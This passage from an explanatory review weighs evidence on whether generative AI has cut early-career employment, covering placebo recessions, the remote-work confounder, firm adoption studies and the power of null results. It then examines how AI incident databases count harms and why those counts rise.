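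If AI were replacing beginners, employers should have cut advertisements for junior roles more than for senior ones. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that the two fell roughly in parallel from spring 2022. Their data come from Lightcast, a company that collects online job advertisements and labels each one junior, intermediate or senior from its title and description. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) also used Lightcast data but measured the experience employers asked for. By 2025, the share of advertisements asking for no more than three years had fallen by about 3 percentage points more in occupations with high AI exposure than in those with low exposure. If an employer still advertises for a junior analyst but now wants four years' experience, the job counts as junior by the first measure but not by the second.

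### The same gap after 2001 and 2008

Earlier recessions offer a placebo test, because generative AI cannot have affected them. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the same triple difference for three periods. They compared workers aged 22 to 24 with those aged 35 to 44, in the most exposed fifth of industries and in the rest, using the same kind of Census Bureau records as Tucker. The figures are changes in log employment, which are close to percentage changes when small:

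| | After 2001 | After 2008 | 2021–22 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −0.108 | −0.259 | −0.143 |
| Young, other industries | +0.062 | −0.090 | +0.082 |
| Older, exposed industries | −0.068 | −0.077 | +0.023 |
| Older, other industries | −0.065 | −0.101 | +0.069 |
| Triple difference | −0.168 | −0.193 | −0.178 |

The recent triple difference lies between those for the two earlier recessions. Because those recessions produced similar gaps without AI, a gap of this size is not distinctive evidence of AI. One likely reason for the earlier gaps is that both recessions hit sectors that now rank as AI-exposed. The first followed the collapse of internet companies, and the second began in finance.

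Older workers' employment in exposed industries fell by about 7% in both earlier periods but rose by about 2% in the recent one, although the margin of error for that rise includes zero. The recent period also had no general recession. In 30 three-year windows between 2004 and 2019 that avoided the 2007–09 recession, the middle 95% of triple differences ran from −0.084 to +0.083, so −0.178 is well outside the usual range. But those windows overlap heavily, so they contain only a few independent periods.

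An ordinary downturn could therefore have caused the gap, but only if it was confined mainly to exposed sectors. Meng and Chen's data do not rule this out. When they shuffled the exposure scores among all industries, only about 0.2% of the shuffles gave a triple difference as large as the real one, but 12.1% did when they shuffled only within broad sectors. This makes it hard to tell the effect of AI exposure from that of some other change that affected whole sectors, such as information or finance. Their measure of sensitivity to interest rates was too weak to show whether monetary policy was that change.

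Their second source, the Current Population Survey of American households, gives less stable results. Between 2022 and the period from July 2025 to September 2026, the triple difference across occupations was −0.127. Weighting each combination of occupation, state and month equally, instead of by its employment, shrinks the estimate to −0.020, which could be due to chance. The Census Bureau records pass the same check, with an estimate of −0.162 for the whole country.

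Young people's employment in exposed occupations hardly changed, while it grew by about 8% in other occupations, so the survey's −0.127 doesn't mean that they lost exposed jobs. Most of the gap appeared after June 2025, since the estimate from November 2022 to that month is only −0.018.

### Remote work

Remote work could make beginners less attractive to hire, because they need supervision and learn from the people around them. In Lambert and Schindler's model, a firm values a junior worker partly for the senior worker they will become. If remote work makes supervision harder or slows learning, the firm shifts its hiring towards experienced workers. The model predicts that junior hiring should fall most where people work from home, even among jobs with the same AI exposure.

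This is difficult to test because the same jobs tend to rank high on both measures. Across 683 occupations, the rank correlation between AI exposure and remote work is 0.77. Software developers are near the top of both rankings and electricians near the bottom. Lambert and Schindler used 243 million records of new hires, mostly from LinkedIn profiles, in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They estimated how much the junior share of new hires changed from 2023 onwards in occupations one standard deviation higher on each measure:

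| | Measure used alone | Both measures together |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work | −1.69 points | −1.42 points |
| AI exposure | −1.34 points | −0.41 points |

The measure used alone takes credit for some of the other's effect. For AI exposure,

estimate alone = estimate with both + (slope × estimate for remote work)

where the slope is how much higher remote work is, on average, in occupations one standard deviation higher in AI exposure. The published figures imply a slope of about 0.655, which gives −0.41 + 0.655 × (−1.42) = −1.34. If remote work is the confounder that Lambert and Schindler take it to be, about 70% of the apparent AI effect on junior hiring belongs to it.

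The estimate for remote work remains significant when any one broad group of occupations is dropped, and it is larger than the estimate for AI exposure in 21 of 24 combinations of measures, outcomes and samples. Firms that actually offered remote or hybrid work in 2021–22 later reduced their shares of junior hires and of job advertisements open to less experienced workers by about 1 percentage point more than other firms with similar AI and remote-work exposure.

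But the comparison may be biased toward remote work. The remote-work measure comes from what employers offered in real advertisements, while the AI measure is a language model's estimate of which tasks AI could speed up. When two causes overlap, a regression tends to attribute more of the effect to the one that is measured better. Lambert and Schindler simulated random error in the AI scores and found that it would rarely reverse the ranking. However, the gap between what AI could do and what firms use it for is probably not random. Jobs that people can do from home are also done on a computer, so the remote-work measure may partly capture how easily firms can use AI.

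The timing also doesn't fit the remote-work explanation well. Remote work spread in 2020, but the junior share of hires turned downwards only in late 2022. Lambert and Schindler suggest that firms changed their hiring once emergency remote-work arrangements had become permanent, which is plausible but hard to check.

Other data fit the remote-work explanation less well. The gap in the payroll study remains largely intact after controlling for remote work, and the study also found a gap among young workers in jobs that people cannot do from home. In Sweden, the extra fall in job advertisements after ChatGPT was about 21% in exposed occupations that people cannot do remotely and close to zero in those they can. If remote work explained the whole AI pattern, one would expect the opposite, though these figures cover advertisements at all levels and so don't directly test whether remote work hurts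 beginners.

### A decline that began before ChatGPT

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* that the decline began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but they leave the cause open. If AI started the decline, conditions in exposed occupations should have worsened after the release and kept worsening as the tools spread.

They first used monthly unemployment insurance claims to estimate the risk of unemployment in 22 broad occupation groups. Risk in the most exposed groups began to rise in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's release. A regression seemed to show a large effect on exposed groups after the release, but the effect disappeared once the researchers allowed those groups to respond differently to the Federal Reserve's interest rate.

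That regression doesn't show that interest rates were the cause, because the pandemic and its aftermath could produce the same relationship. Rates were near zero in 2020 and 2021, when office workers were less likely to lose their jobs because they could work from home, and were high from 2023. Unemployment insurance claims also leave out most of the people in question, because a graduate who has never had a job usually cannot claim.

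The second analysis uses more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles to study graduates. For each month, Frank and colleagues compared a graduating class's share of new first jobs in the tenth of occupations most exposed to AI with its share of all new first jobs. If the class of 2022 took 20% of all new first jobs but only 18% of the exposed ones, its gap would be −10%. The classes of 2021 and 2022 fell behind earlier classes on this measure months before ChatGPT's release. They also fell behind in well-paid jobs, and neither gap changed sharply at the release, so something broader than AI exposure was already affecting them.

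When the researchers gave every class the same 12 months to find a first job, the 2023 graduates who took jobs exposed to AI found them faster than their classmates, the same pattern as in earlier classes. Without that limit, the 2023 and 2024 graduates in exposed jobs appeared to have searched longer than their classmates, which seemed to point to AI. That result was misleading because the data end in December 2024, so the newest classes had less time in which a late first job could appear.

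Another of their results gives more support to an AI effect. First jobs with higher AI exposure paid more before ChatGPT's release, and this advantage shrank by about 70% afterwards. The salaries are a data company's estimates, and the comparison doesn't show whether the advantage was already shrinking before the release.

An early start rules out AI as the cause of the first part of the decline, but not of what came later. One cause may have replaced another, both here and in the payroll data. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, find that American job advertisements shifted away from exposed jobs after the third quarter of 2023, when AI tools for businesses were arriving. They rated exposure from the text of 9.4 million advertisements and used a version of Kitagawa's formula to break down the decline in exposure. A changed mix of jobs accounts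 for 52% of the decline, changed tasks within similar jobs for 39%, and the interaction of the two for the rest. Studies that give each occupation a fixed exposure score miss the changes in tasks.

However, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis that Frank and colleagues cite also used Lightcast data and found that the relative decline in advertisements for jobs exposed to AI began before ChatGPT's release. The estimated start of the decline therefore depends on how researchers measure exposure.

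### Did the firms that adopted AI cut junior jobs?

If AI is replacing beginners, junior employment should fall more at firms that use it than at similar firms that don't. Testing this requires data on adoption, not just exposure.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses Danish data to test whether AI chatbots explain the fall in early-career jobs. It links a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations with high AI exposure, to official employment records. Early-career employment had fallen in several of these occupations, as in the United States. But the early-career share of employment changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not. The estimate rules out a difference of more than about a third of a percentage point.

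About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbot use. The estimate allows a fall of at most 0.33 points in the early-career share at these workplaces. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that this could have lowered the overall share by at most 0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 points. The overall share actually fell by about 0.6 points between October 2022 and December 2024, so chatbot adoption would explain less than a quarter of the fall.

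One reply is that the comparison group used chatbots too. At workplaces where the employer did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used them at work, and employer initiatives nearly doubled that share. Suppose the effect is proportional to use, and 40% of workers use chatbots at workplaces without initiatives and 80% at workplaces with them. Average use is then 0.57 × 40 + 0.43 × 80 = 57%. If 40 extra points of use could have lowered the early-career share by 0.33 points, 57 points could have lowered it by 0.47, most of the 0.6-point fall. This is a worst case, because the best estimate of the difference between the two kinds of workplace is close to zero, but the Danish data allow for a larger total effect of chatbots than the 0.14 figure suggests.

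Another reply is that firms that adopted chatbots differ from other firms. If firms that were starting to grow faster were also quicker to encourage chatbots, they might have hired more beginners even without AI. That would violate the parallel trends assumption and could hide a loss of beginners' jobs caused by AI.

Firms may also have stopped hiring beginners because they expected AI to do the work later. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such hiring freezes as a possible cause of the Danish decline. A freeze would still be an effect of AI, but it can occur at firms that have never bought a chatbot. There is some evidence against this explanation. In an experiment that Frank and colleagues describe, employers who saw evidence of what AI can do raised their estimates of how much office work it could automate but did not change their hiring plans.

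AI can also affect non-adopters through the market. If a marketing agency uses chatbots to undercut its rivals, the rivals may stop hiring, and comparing them with the agency would make AI seem good for junior jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that spillovers are small because 99.5% of workers who don't use chatbots said that AI had not affected their earnings. But the survey covered people with jobs, so it left out those whom the rivals never hired.

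Finally, the Danish employment records end in December 2024. Sweden's gap was still widening in early 2025, and most of the gap in the American household survey appeared after June 2025. An effect with that timing would be mostly or entirely missing from the Danish study.

### Slower junior hiring at American adopters

Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found the opposite for the United States. According to Lambert and Schindler, their study used CVs and job advertisements, and counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to integrate generative AI into its work. From 2023, junior employment at these firms fell relative to other firms because the adopters hired fewer juniors, rather than because more juniors left or were promoted.

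Both findings could be right, because the two studies define adoption differently. The Danish study counts a workplace as an adopter if it encourages staff to use a chatbot, which may barely change which workers it needs. The other study counts firms that hire specialists to build AI into their operations, which is a much larger commitment. Suppose 5% of Danish workplaces hired such specialists and their early-career share fell by 2 points, while the share didn't change at another 38% that only encouraged chatbot use. The average fall among all adopters would be 2 × 5/43 = 0.23 points, too small for the Danish study to rule out.

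Humlum and Vestergaard also looked at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, provided their own chatbots and trained staff to use them, and found no detectable fall in early-career jobs there either. This counts somewhat against the idea that deeper adoption explains the difference, although training staff to use a chatbot is not the same as redesigning their work around one.

The American result could also reflect the kind of firm that advertises for AI specialists. Many of these firms may be technology companies that hired heavily during the pandemic and would have cut back even without AI. Frank and colleagues point out that, in the study's overall figures, junior employment had already levelled off relative to senior employment by mid-2022, before ChatGPT's release. A useful test would be to compare these firms with others that grew equally fast in 2020 and 2021 but never advertised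 for an AI specialist. If junior hiring slowed as much in the second group, the pandemic boom would be the better explanation.

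## How much a finding of no effect rules out

The Danish study of workplaces that encouraged chatbots detected no loss of early-career jobs, but its margin of error was wide enough that chatbots could still explain part of the decline. Most null results leave similar uncertainty. A result is null, or "not statistically significant", when chance could plausibly have produced the estimate even if AI did nothing. This does not establish that the true effect is zero, which no sample can do. A null result can only rule out effects above a certain size, and that size differs greatly between studies.

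### Confidence intervals and minimum detectable effects

A 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. If researchers repeated a sound study many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. A result is not significant at the 5% level when its interval includes zero, but the data are also compatible with every other value in the interval.

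Two estimates of the employment gap between young workers in the most and least exposed occupations are both statistically insignificant, but one rules out much more than the other. The American Community Survey estimate has an interval from −5.5 to +1.1 points, which rules out a gap as large as the 13 points found in payroll data for the same years. The payroll estimate with all three controls has an interval from −19 to +3, which rules out very little.

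Before collecting data, researchers can work out how large an effect would have to be for their study to find it. Statistical power is the chance that a study gets a significant result when there is a real effect of a given size. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect for which that chance reaches a chosen level, usually 80%:

minimum detectable effect ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

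An estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level. For 80% of estimates to pass that threshold, the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 standard errors from zero.

The payroll estimate with all three controls has a standard error of 5.7 points, so its minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × 5.7 = 16 points. If AI really lowered young workers' employment growth in exposed occupations by 8 points, the chance of a significant result would be only 29%, so the study would probably miss a loss that matters a great deal to people looking for work. Only estimates beyond about 11 points would be significant, so if the study did detect the 8-point loss, it would overstate it by at least 40%.

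### How an effect on a few workers disappears in the total

Even a precise study can miss an effect by averaging it over too many people. If AI affects only one group, then

effect on the total = group's share of the total × effect on the group

In the payroll sample, the exposed occupations had fewer young workers in June 2026 than if they had kept pace with the other occupations. The shortfall was 12 for every 100 young workers they had at the start. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that 22- to 25-year-olds make up less than 10% of the sample. Even if AI caused the whole shortfall and none of the missing workers found other jobs, total employment would be less than 1.2% lower. The sample grew by about 6% over the period, and nobody could tell from that figure alone whether it would have grown by about 7% without AI.

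Dilution also raises the minimum detectable effect. If the standard error for total employment is 1 point, the total has to fall by 2.8 points for the study to have 80% power. A group that makes up a tenth of the workforce would have to lose 28% of its jobs to cause such a fall.

Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, used the Current Population Survey of American households to compare employment in the first halves of 2023 and 2026. They estimated how much AI's ability to do each occupation's work had grown since before chatbots. Total employment did not change significantly more in occupations where that ability had grown more. But the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for each standard deviation of that growth, which is roughly the gap between an average office job and an average computing job.

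Workers under 30 hold about a quarter of the jobs in these occupations, so an 8% fall among them lowers the total by about 2%, which is close to the estimate for all workers. The null result for the total is therefore consistent with the loss among young workers. The same comparison for 2017 to 2022 shows no such loss, although Dominski and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the recent loss.

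### Three null results from one household survey

Three of the most cited null results come from the Current Population Survey.

Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale, studied the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low AI exposure stayed steady, and the share of unemployed people who came from exposed jobs did not grow, according to the researchers' summary for Brookings, *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than it did after the arrival of computers or the internet, but the faster change began before ChatGPT's release. In its analysis of 14 October 2026, the lab still found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment (EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026)).

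The researchers accept that their method could miss a small effect, which they compare to "a small fire starting on the stove", though it would detect a large one, like the house burning down. Fortune's *The Gen Z hiring nightmare is real* (2025) reports a similar distinction between lightning strikes and house fires.

Bharat Chandar also found little overall effect on employment in exposed occupations in a June 2025 paper, using survey data up to early 2025. According to Dominski and colleagues' description of the paper, among the most exposed quarter of occupations, those with many graduates, such as software development, grew, while those with few, such as customer service, shrank. An average near zero can therefore come from gains and losses that cancel out, and a larger sample would not reveal them unless someone split the average. In Dominski and colleagues' own data, which run to mid-2026,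 most of the loss of young workers is again in office and customer service jobs. Chandar's payroll work with Brynjolfsson and Chen likewise found no economy-wide displacement up to June 2026.

Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), in *AI and Jobs*, compared unemployment in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, updated the comparison with their code:

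| Rise in unemployment rate since 2022 | Most exposed fifth | Least exposed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| To early 2025 | 0.30 points | 0.94 points |
| To 2026 | 0.77 points | 0.85 points |

Both versions show no extra unemployment among exposed workers. But the gap in their favour shrank from 0.64 points to 0.08, so exposed workers did worse than the others in the most recent year or so. Neither source gives a confidence interval for these figures, and the change could be noise.

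Eckhardt and Goldschlag also tried four other measures of exposure. With two of them, including the GPT-4 rating that the payroll study uses, unemployment among the most exposed workers rose by 0.2 to 0.3 points relative to everyone else. They consider these differences very small, and stress that exposed workers differ from others in education and pay, so even a large difference would not have shown that AI was the cause.

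The unemployment rate is also a poor measure of whether graduates are failing to get first jobs in a particular occupation. The survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, and a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a café counts as an employed café worker. Dominski and colleagues found no rise in unemployment among young workers in the occupations where their numbers fell, which suggests that fewer people entered those occupations. Some might have stopped looking for work, but Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in summer 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed.

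All three null results rely on the same survey, so the same sampling error can affect them all, and they are not independent confirmations. The survey is also too small to answer the payroll study's question. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to repeat their payroll analysis with the survey data and found the numbers very noisy once they divided workers by both age and occupation.

### If every saved hour became a lost job

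In November 2026, the two researchers who had compared the recent employment gap with earlier recessions worked out how much job loss these null results leave possible. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, set the results against an extreme case in which employers turn all the time that AI saves into job cuts. The calculation has four steps:

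1. In surveys by Alexander Bick and colleagues, employed Americans aged 18 to 64 spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026.
2. Workers reported that it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their working hours.
3. Over the dates that match the Budget Lab comparison, saved time divided by AI time is 0.36, or about 22 minutes saved per hour of use. If every saved hour became a lost job, an occupation that did 10% of its work with AI would lose about 3.6% of its employment. Meng and Chen call this full conversion.
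4. They re-estimated the employment comparisons from the survey data and calculated the largest response to AI use that each confidence interval allows.

| | Budget Lab comparison | Chandar comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Period | early 2022 to early 2026 | late 2022 to early 2025 |
| Employment in exposed occupations, relative to others | +1.3% | +0.6% |
| 95% confidence interval | −5.0% to +7.6% | −4.9% to +6.3% |
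| Largest response allowed | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Full conversion | 0.36 | 0.35 |

(The percentages are changes in log employment.)

Neither comparison rules out full conversion, in which employers turn every saved hour into a job cut, because the largest response each allows is above that level. AI is used for only some working hours, which limits how far even full conversion could lower employment. In the Budget Lab comparison, a 5.0% fall corresponds to a response of 0.39, which implies that exposed occupations did about 13 percentage points more of their work with AI than the others. Full conversion would then lower their relative employment by only 0.36 × 13, or about 4.6%. The interval implies a standard error of about 3.2 points and a minimum detectable effect of about 9%, so this comparison would have had only about a 30% chance of producing a significant result under full conversion.

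A third test used a different official employment dataset covering 686 occupations from May 2022 to May 2025. Its standard error is much smaller, at 0.76% for each standard deviation of exposure, which gives a minimum detectable effect of 2.1%. But full conversion would have reduced employment by only 1.2% to 1.4% by May 2025, because workers used AI less in those years. If the estimate stayed the same, the standard error would have to be 51% to 64% smaller for the interval to exclude full conversion.

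### What the calculation assumes

Meng and Chen's bounds depend on the same parallel trends assumption as other comparisons of exposed and less exposed occupations. Meng and Chen also assume that there are no spillovers between occupations, that AI use has the same proportional effect on employment in every occupation, and that the people in the time-use surveys resemble those in the employment data.

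The calculation also requires the hours of AI use in each occupation, which the surveys do not measure in enough detail. Meng and Chen therefore assume that hours are proportional to an exposure score, which combines what AI can do with what people use the chatbot Claude for. If AI hours rose just over 10% more steeply with exposure than they assume, the Budget Lab comparison would rule out full conversion after all. But the limited evidence, which covers 22 broad groups of occupations, shows hours rising only about a quarter as steeply as assumed, with a wide margin of error. If the same held for detailed occupations, the null results would rule out even less.

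Meng and Chen chose which occupations to include, how to match occupation codes and how to weight them after they knew the relevant results. They disclose this, but it matters more than usual because 0.39 and 0.36 are so close. In an earlier version, one variant of the Budget Lab comparison, which removed the trend from 2015 to 2019, did exclude full conversion. That result disappeared when they calculated the interval with almost 2 million random draws instead of 499, and the bound is now 0.38.

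### What the null results do exclude

A study's failure to rule out an effect is not evidence that the effect happened. A survey of ten people could not rule out mass unemployment, but nobody would take that as a sign of it. In the Budget Lab comparison, the best estimate is that employment in exposed occupations grew slightly more than elsewhere (+1.3%). Under full conversion the true figure would be −4.6%, so chance would have had to raise the estimate by about 5.9 points. With a standard error of 3.2 points, an error at least that large in that direction happens only about 3% of the time. Full conversion is just inside the conventional confidence interval, but much smaller losses, or none, fit the data far better.

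Even if employers turned all the hours saved into job cuts, the economy as a whole would lose only 1.4% to 2.2% of its jobs, the same share as the hours saved. The loss could be larger, because employers may also cut hiring in anticipation. Anyone who claims that AI had already destroyed, say, a fifth of the jobs in exposed occupations by early 2026 has to explain why employment there was at most about 5% lower relative to other occupations.

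A comparison between occupations cannot detect losses that hit all of them equally, but total employment and unemployment give some indication of such losses. Unemployment rose by less than 1 point in both the most and least exposed fifths, while total employment in the payroll sample grew. AI could have removed 10% of all jobs without a visible collapse only if other causes had created nearly as many, or if a huge number of people had stopped looking for work.

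A finding of no effect limits how large the effect could have been only for the period the study covers. Dominski and colleagues found losses among young workers of 3% to 5% over three-year periods ending in 2025, and about 8% over those ending in 2026, so a null result from early 2025 is weak evidence about the labour market a year later. More frequent surveys would help only partly. Meng and Chen recommend measuring AI hours by occupation alongside employment, because even a precise employment estimate is hard to interpret without knowing how much people in those jobs used AI. Beech (2026) reports in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* that existing US government surveys often ask firms only yes-or-no questions about AI, and do not connect the answers to what happens to the firms' workers.

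## Why counts of AI incidents rise

Counts of AI incidents can rise because AI does more harm, because more people use it, or because journalists and researchers notice more of what goes wrong. Unlike exam averages and employment rates, which are based on a known number of students or workers, these counts usually come without such a total.

The best-known count comes from the AI Incident Database, a public archive launched in 2020. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of the field, gives the database's totals as 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The yearly total stayed below 100 until 2022.

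### The count as a product

A count of incidents is the product of four factors:

recorded incidents = amount of AI use × harm per use × chance of being noticed × chance of being recorded

Harm per use is the number of harmful events per unit of use, such as per million conversations. An event counts as noticed when a news story, court filing or other public source connects it with AI. The last factor is the chance that the database's editors then add the event.

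The count is the product of several factors, so its growth is found by multiplying together the growth of each factor. The count grew by a factor of 362/233 = 1.55. If use doubled and the other two chances stayed the same, harm per use changed by a factor of 1.55/2 = 0.78, a fall of 22%. If the chance of recording also doubled, harm per use changed by a factor of 1.55/4 = 0.39, a fall of 61%.

| Growth in AI use | Growth in the chance of noticing and recording | Implied change in harm per use |
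|---|---|---|
| None | None | +55% |
| ×1.55 | None | 0% |
| ×2 | None | −22% |
| ×2 | ×2 | −61% |

All four rows fit the two totals equally well. Chance is unlikely to explain the rise, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 1.32 to 1.83 if incidents occur independently.

The factors also affect each other. When more people use AI, more journalists write about it, which raises the chance that someone notices a harmful event. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, attributes part of the rise to greater media scrutiny (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*). Better technology can keep incidents out of the count, since the victim of a convincing deepfake may never find out that AI was involved.

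### How the AI Incident Database collects and merges reports

The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, and its editors also search for cases. Under the rules in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), an incident needs a specific event and someone or something that it harmed or nearly harmed. The editors leave out an event if they judge that the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system.

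Editors of the AI Incident Database attach every report about the same event to a single incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the archive when it had over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, or about four reports per incident. A second newspaper article or a later lawsuit about an event does not add an incident, but wider coverage raises the count because more events get their first report.

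Merging also makes the count a poor measure of how much harm occurred. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused many families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues describe the dilemma of whether to count this as one incident or one per family. Booth cites an estimate that the chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour in early 2026. The guide tells editors not to create a record for every image or post in a campaign, so thousands of harmful images may add only a few incidents to the count.

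The count also depends on how much work the editors do. Atherton's (2026) *AI Incident Roundup* reports that they added 108 incidents between November 2025 and January 2026. They added 109 from February to April, and Atherton's August roundup gives 148 for May to July. These figures go by the date an incident was entered, and many of the events are older. For the February to April batch, Atherton had searched news and fact-checking sites in the Balkans and found scam videos that the database had missed, including several Croatian and Bulgarian ones from 2024.

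That batch includes at least eight events from 2024 and twelve from 2025. The database dates incidents by when they happened, so these additions raise the totals for past years. The 2025 edition of the AI Index gave 233 incidents for 2024, a figure that probably leaves out anything added since. If neither yearly total includes the new events, adding them gives 241 for 2024 and 374 for 2025. The ratio is still 1.55, but a search that turned up mostly recent events would have made the growth look faster.

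### Incidents as a share of AI news

The OECD's monitor records far more incidents than the AI Incident Database. According to Stanford HAI, the monitor averaged 326 a month over the six months to January 2026, with a peak of 435 in January. The database has about 30 a month for 2025. Both projects draw on the world's news, so most of this elevenfold gap must come from how they find and define incidents.

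The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor automatically identifies incidents from news articles. A news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents (AI led to harm), hazards (AI could plausibly lead to harm) and everything else. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to form a separate event, so a long-running story can count more than once.

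The overview gives the number of incidents and hazards identified per day as around 10 in one place and around 30 in another. The monitor's running total suggests a figure in between. It rose from about 14,557 in late April 2026 to about 18,100 in early October, or 22 a day, although some of the additions may be older events.

Some events are plainly mislabeled as AI incidents. In April 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed a Korean brokerage's AI system as an "AI incident" for blocking fraud. Such mistakes inflate the count, but they affect its growth only if they become more or less common.

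The number of incidents in the monitor has risen, but their share of all AI news events has been roughly stable or falling. According to the monitor's page, incidents have "actually gone down as a share of all AI news". This is evidence that growing danger is not the only cause of the rise. If newspapers covered everything about AI twice as closely, reported incidents and other AI news would both double, and the share would stay the same.

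The volume of AI news doesn't measure how much people use AI, because it also includes product launches, investment and politics. Suppose there are 1,000 AI news events a day, of which 20 are incidents. If an investment boom doubles the other news to 1,960 events and incidents double to 40, incidents are still 2% of the total. A stable share of incidents in AI news therefore doesn't show that harm, or harm per use, is stable.

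The share also depends on what journalists find interesting. The hundredth deepfake scam is less newsworthy than the first, even if its victims lose just as much. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, divides the monitor's reports into 14 themes and finds that the share of coverage rose for some and fell for others. An earlier analysis by the AI Incident Database found that coverage of robot accidents declined after 2018, while reports on self-driving vehicles kept growing.

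### Better denominators

A good denominator measures the opportunities for a particular harm. For crashes of self-driving cars, that is the distance driven. For chatbots that encourage delusions, it could be hours of conversation, and for coding agents that delete databases, the number of tasks in which the agent has permission to delete things.

Users are the easiest to count, but incidents per user can be a misleading rate. Generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years, according to HaystackID's summary of the AI Index, so the number of users can't double again, though the number of queries per user can. If harm depends on hours of use, dividing incidents by users will make AI look more dangerous whenever the same people use it more.

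Hours of use are a better denominator, though the available figures rarely match the incidents. In the surveys that Meng and Chen used, the share of American working hours spent with generative AI rose by about half between late 2024 and mid-2026. Incidents grew by a similar proportion, but over a different period, and much of the harm in the database has nothing to do with work. Scams using synthetic media were the largest group in Atherton's batch of 109 incidents, with 22. The victims of these scams don't have to use AI themselves, so the right denominator would be the number of people who saw the fake advertisements, which only the platforms that showed the advertisements could supply.

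Incident rates for individual companies are even harder to calculate. Booth reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer, often because nobody knows which tool made a fake video. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure.

With a denominator for each period, analysts can use Poisson regression, a standard model for counts:

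ln(expected incidents in year t) = ln(use in year t) + α + βt

The term ln(use) is the exposure offset. Its coefficient is fixed at 1, so the model assumes that doubling use doubles the expected count. Recorded incidents per unit of use then change by a factor of exp(β) each year. If use doubled between 2024 and 2025, β = ln(362/233) − ln 2 = −0.25, and exp(−0.25) = 0.78, the same 22% fall as before.

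The regression gives a 95% confidence interval for the change in recorded incidents per use, from a fall of 34% to a fall of 8%. The interval covers only chance variation in the count, not uncertainty about how much use grew. If use grew by 30% instead of doubling, the estimate becomes a rise of 20%, well outside the interval. The interval is also too narrow if incidents come in clusters, as they do when one scam campaign or faulty software update causes several. A negative binomial model allows for this. Neither model separates harm per use from the chance that an incident is noticed and recorded, because the offset accounts only for use.

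Different harms need different denominators, so it makes sense to fit the model to each type separately. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* makes this easier by using language models to sort the AI Incident Database's records by cause and type of harm. Booth used it to show that reports of malicious use, such as scams and disinformation, had grown eightfold since 2022, while reports of discrimination fell in 2025. In the tracker, the share of incidents caused by a lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021, but the growth in scams would lower that share even if such failures had not become rarer.

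The automated labels need checking as well. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) described a pilot that compared eight language models with two expert reviewers. If one model replaces another partway through a series, some of the shift between incident types may come from the new model.

### Measuring how much goes unrecorded

Other industries have estimated the share of incidents that gets recorded. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States reached the aviation regulator's reporting systems. At that rate, better reporting cannot raise the count by more than about 10%. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI incidents.

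One way to estimate the total number of AI incidents is capture–recapture, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose one database has 300 incidents, another has 200, and 60 appear in both. The second database includes 60 of the first one's 300, or 20%. If it included 20% of all incidents, there were 200/0.2 = 1,000 in total. Repeating this each year would show whether the total had grown or only the databases' coverage.

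Estimating the total number of incidents from the overlap between two databases assumes that appearing in one doesn't make an incident more likely to appear in the other. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor both rely on news, so a famous incident is likely to be in both and an obscure one in neither. That makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. A source that doesn't depend on journalists, such as hospital records or insurance claims, would work better as the second database.

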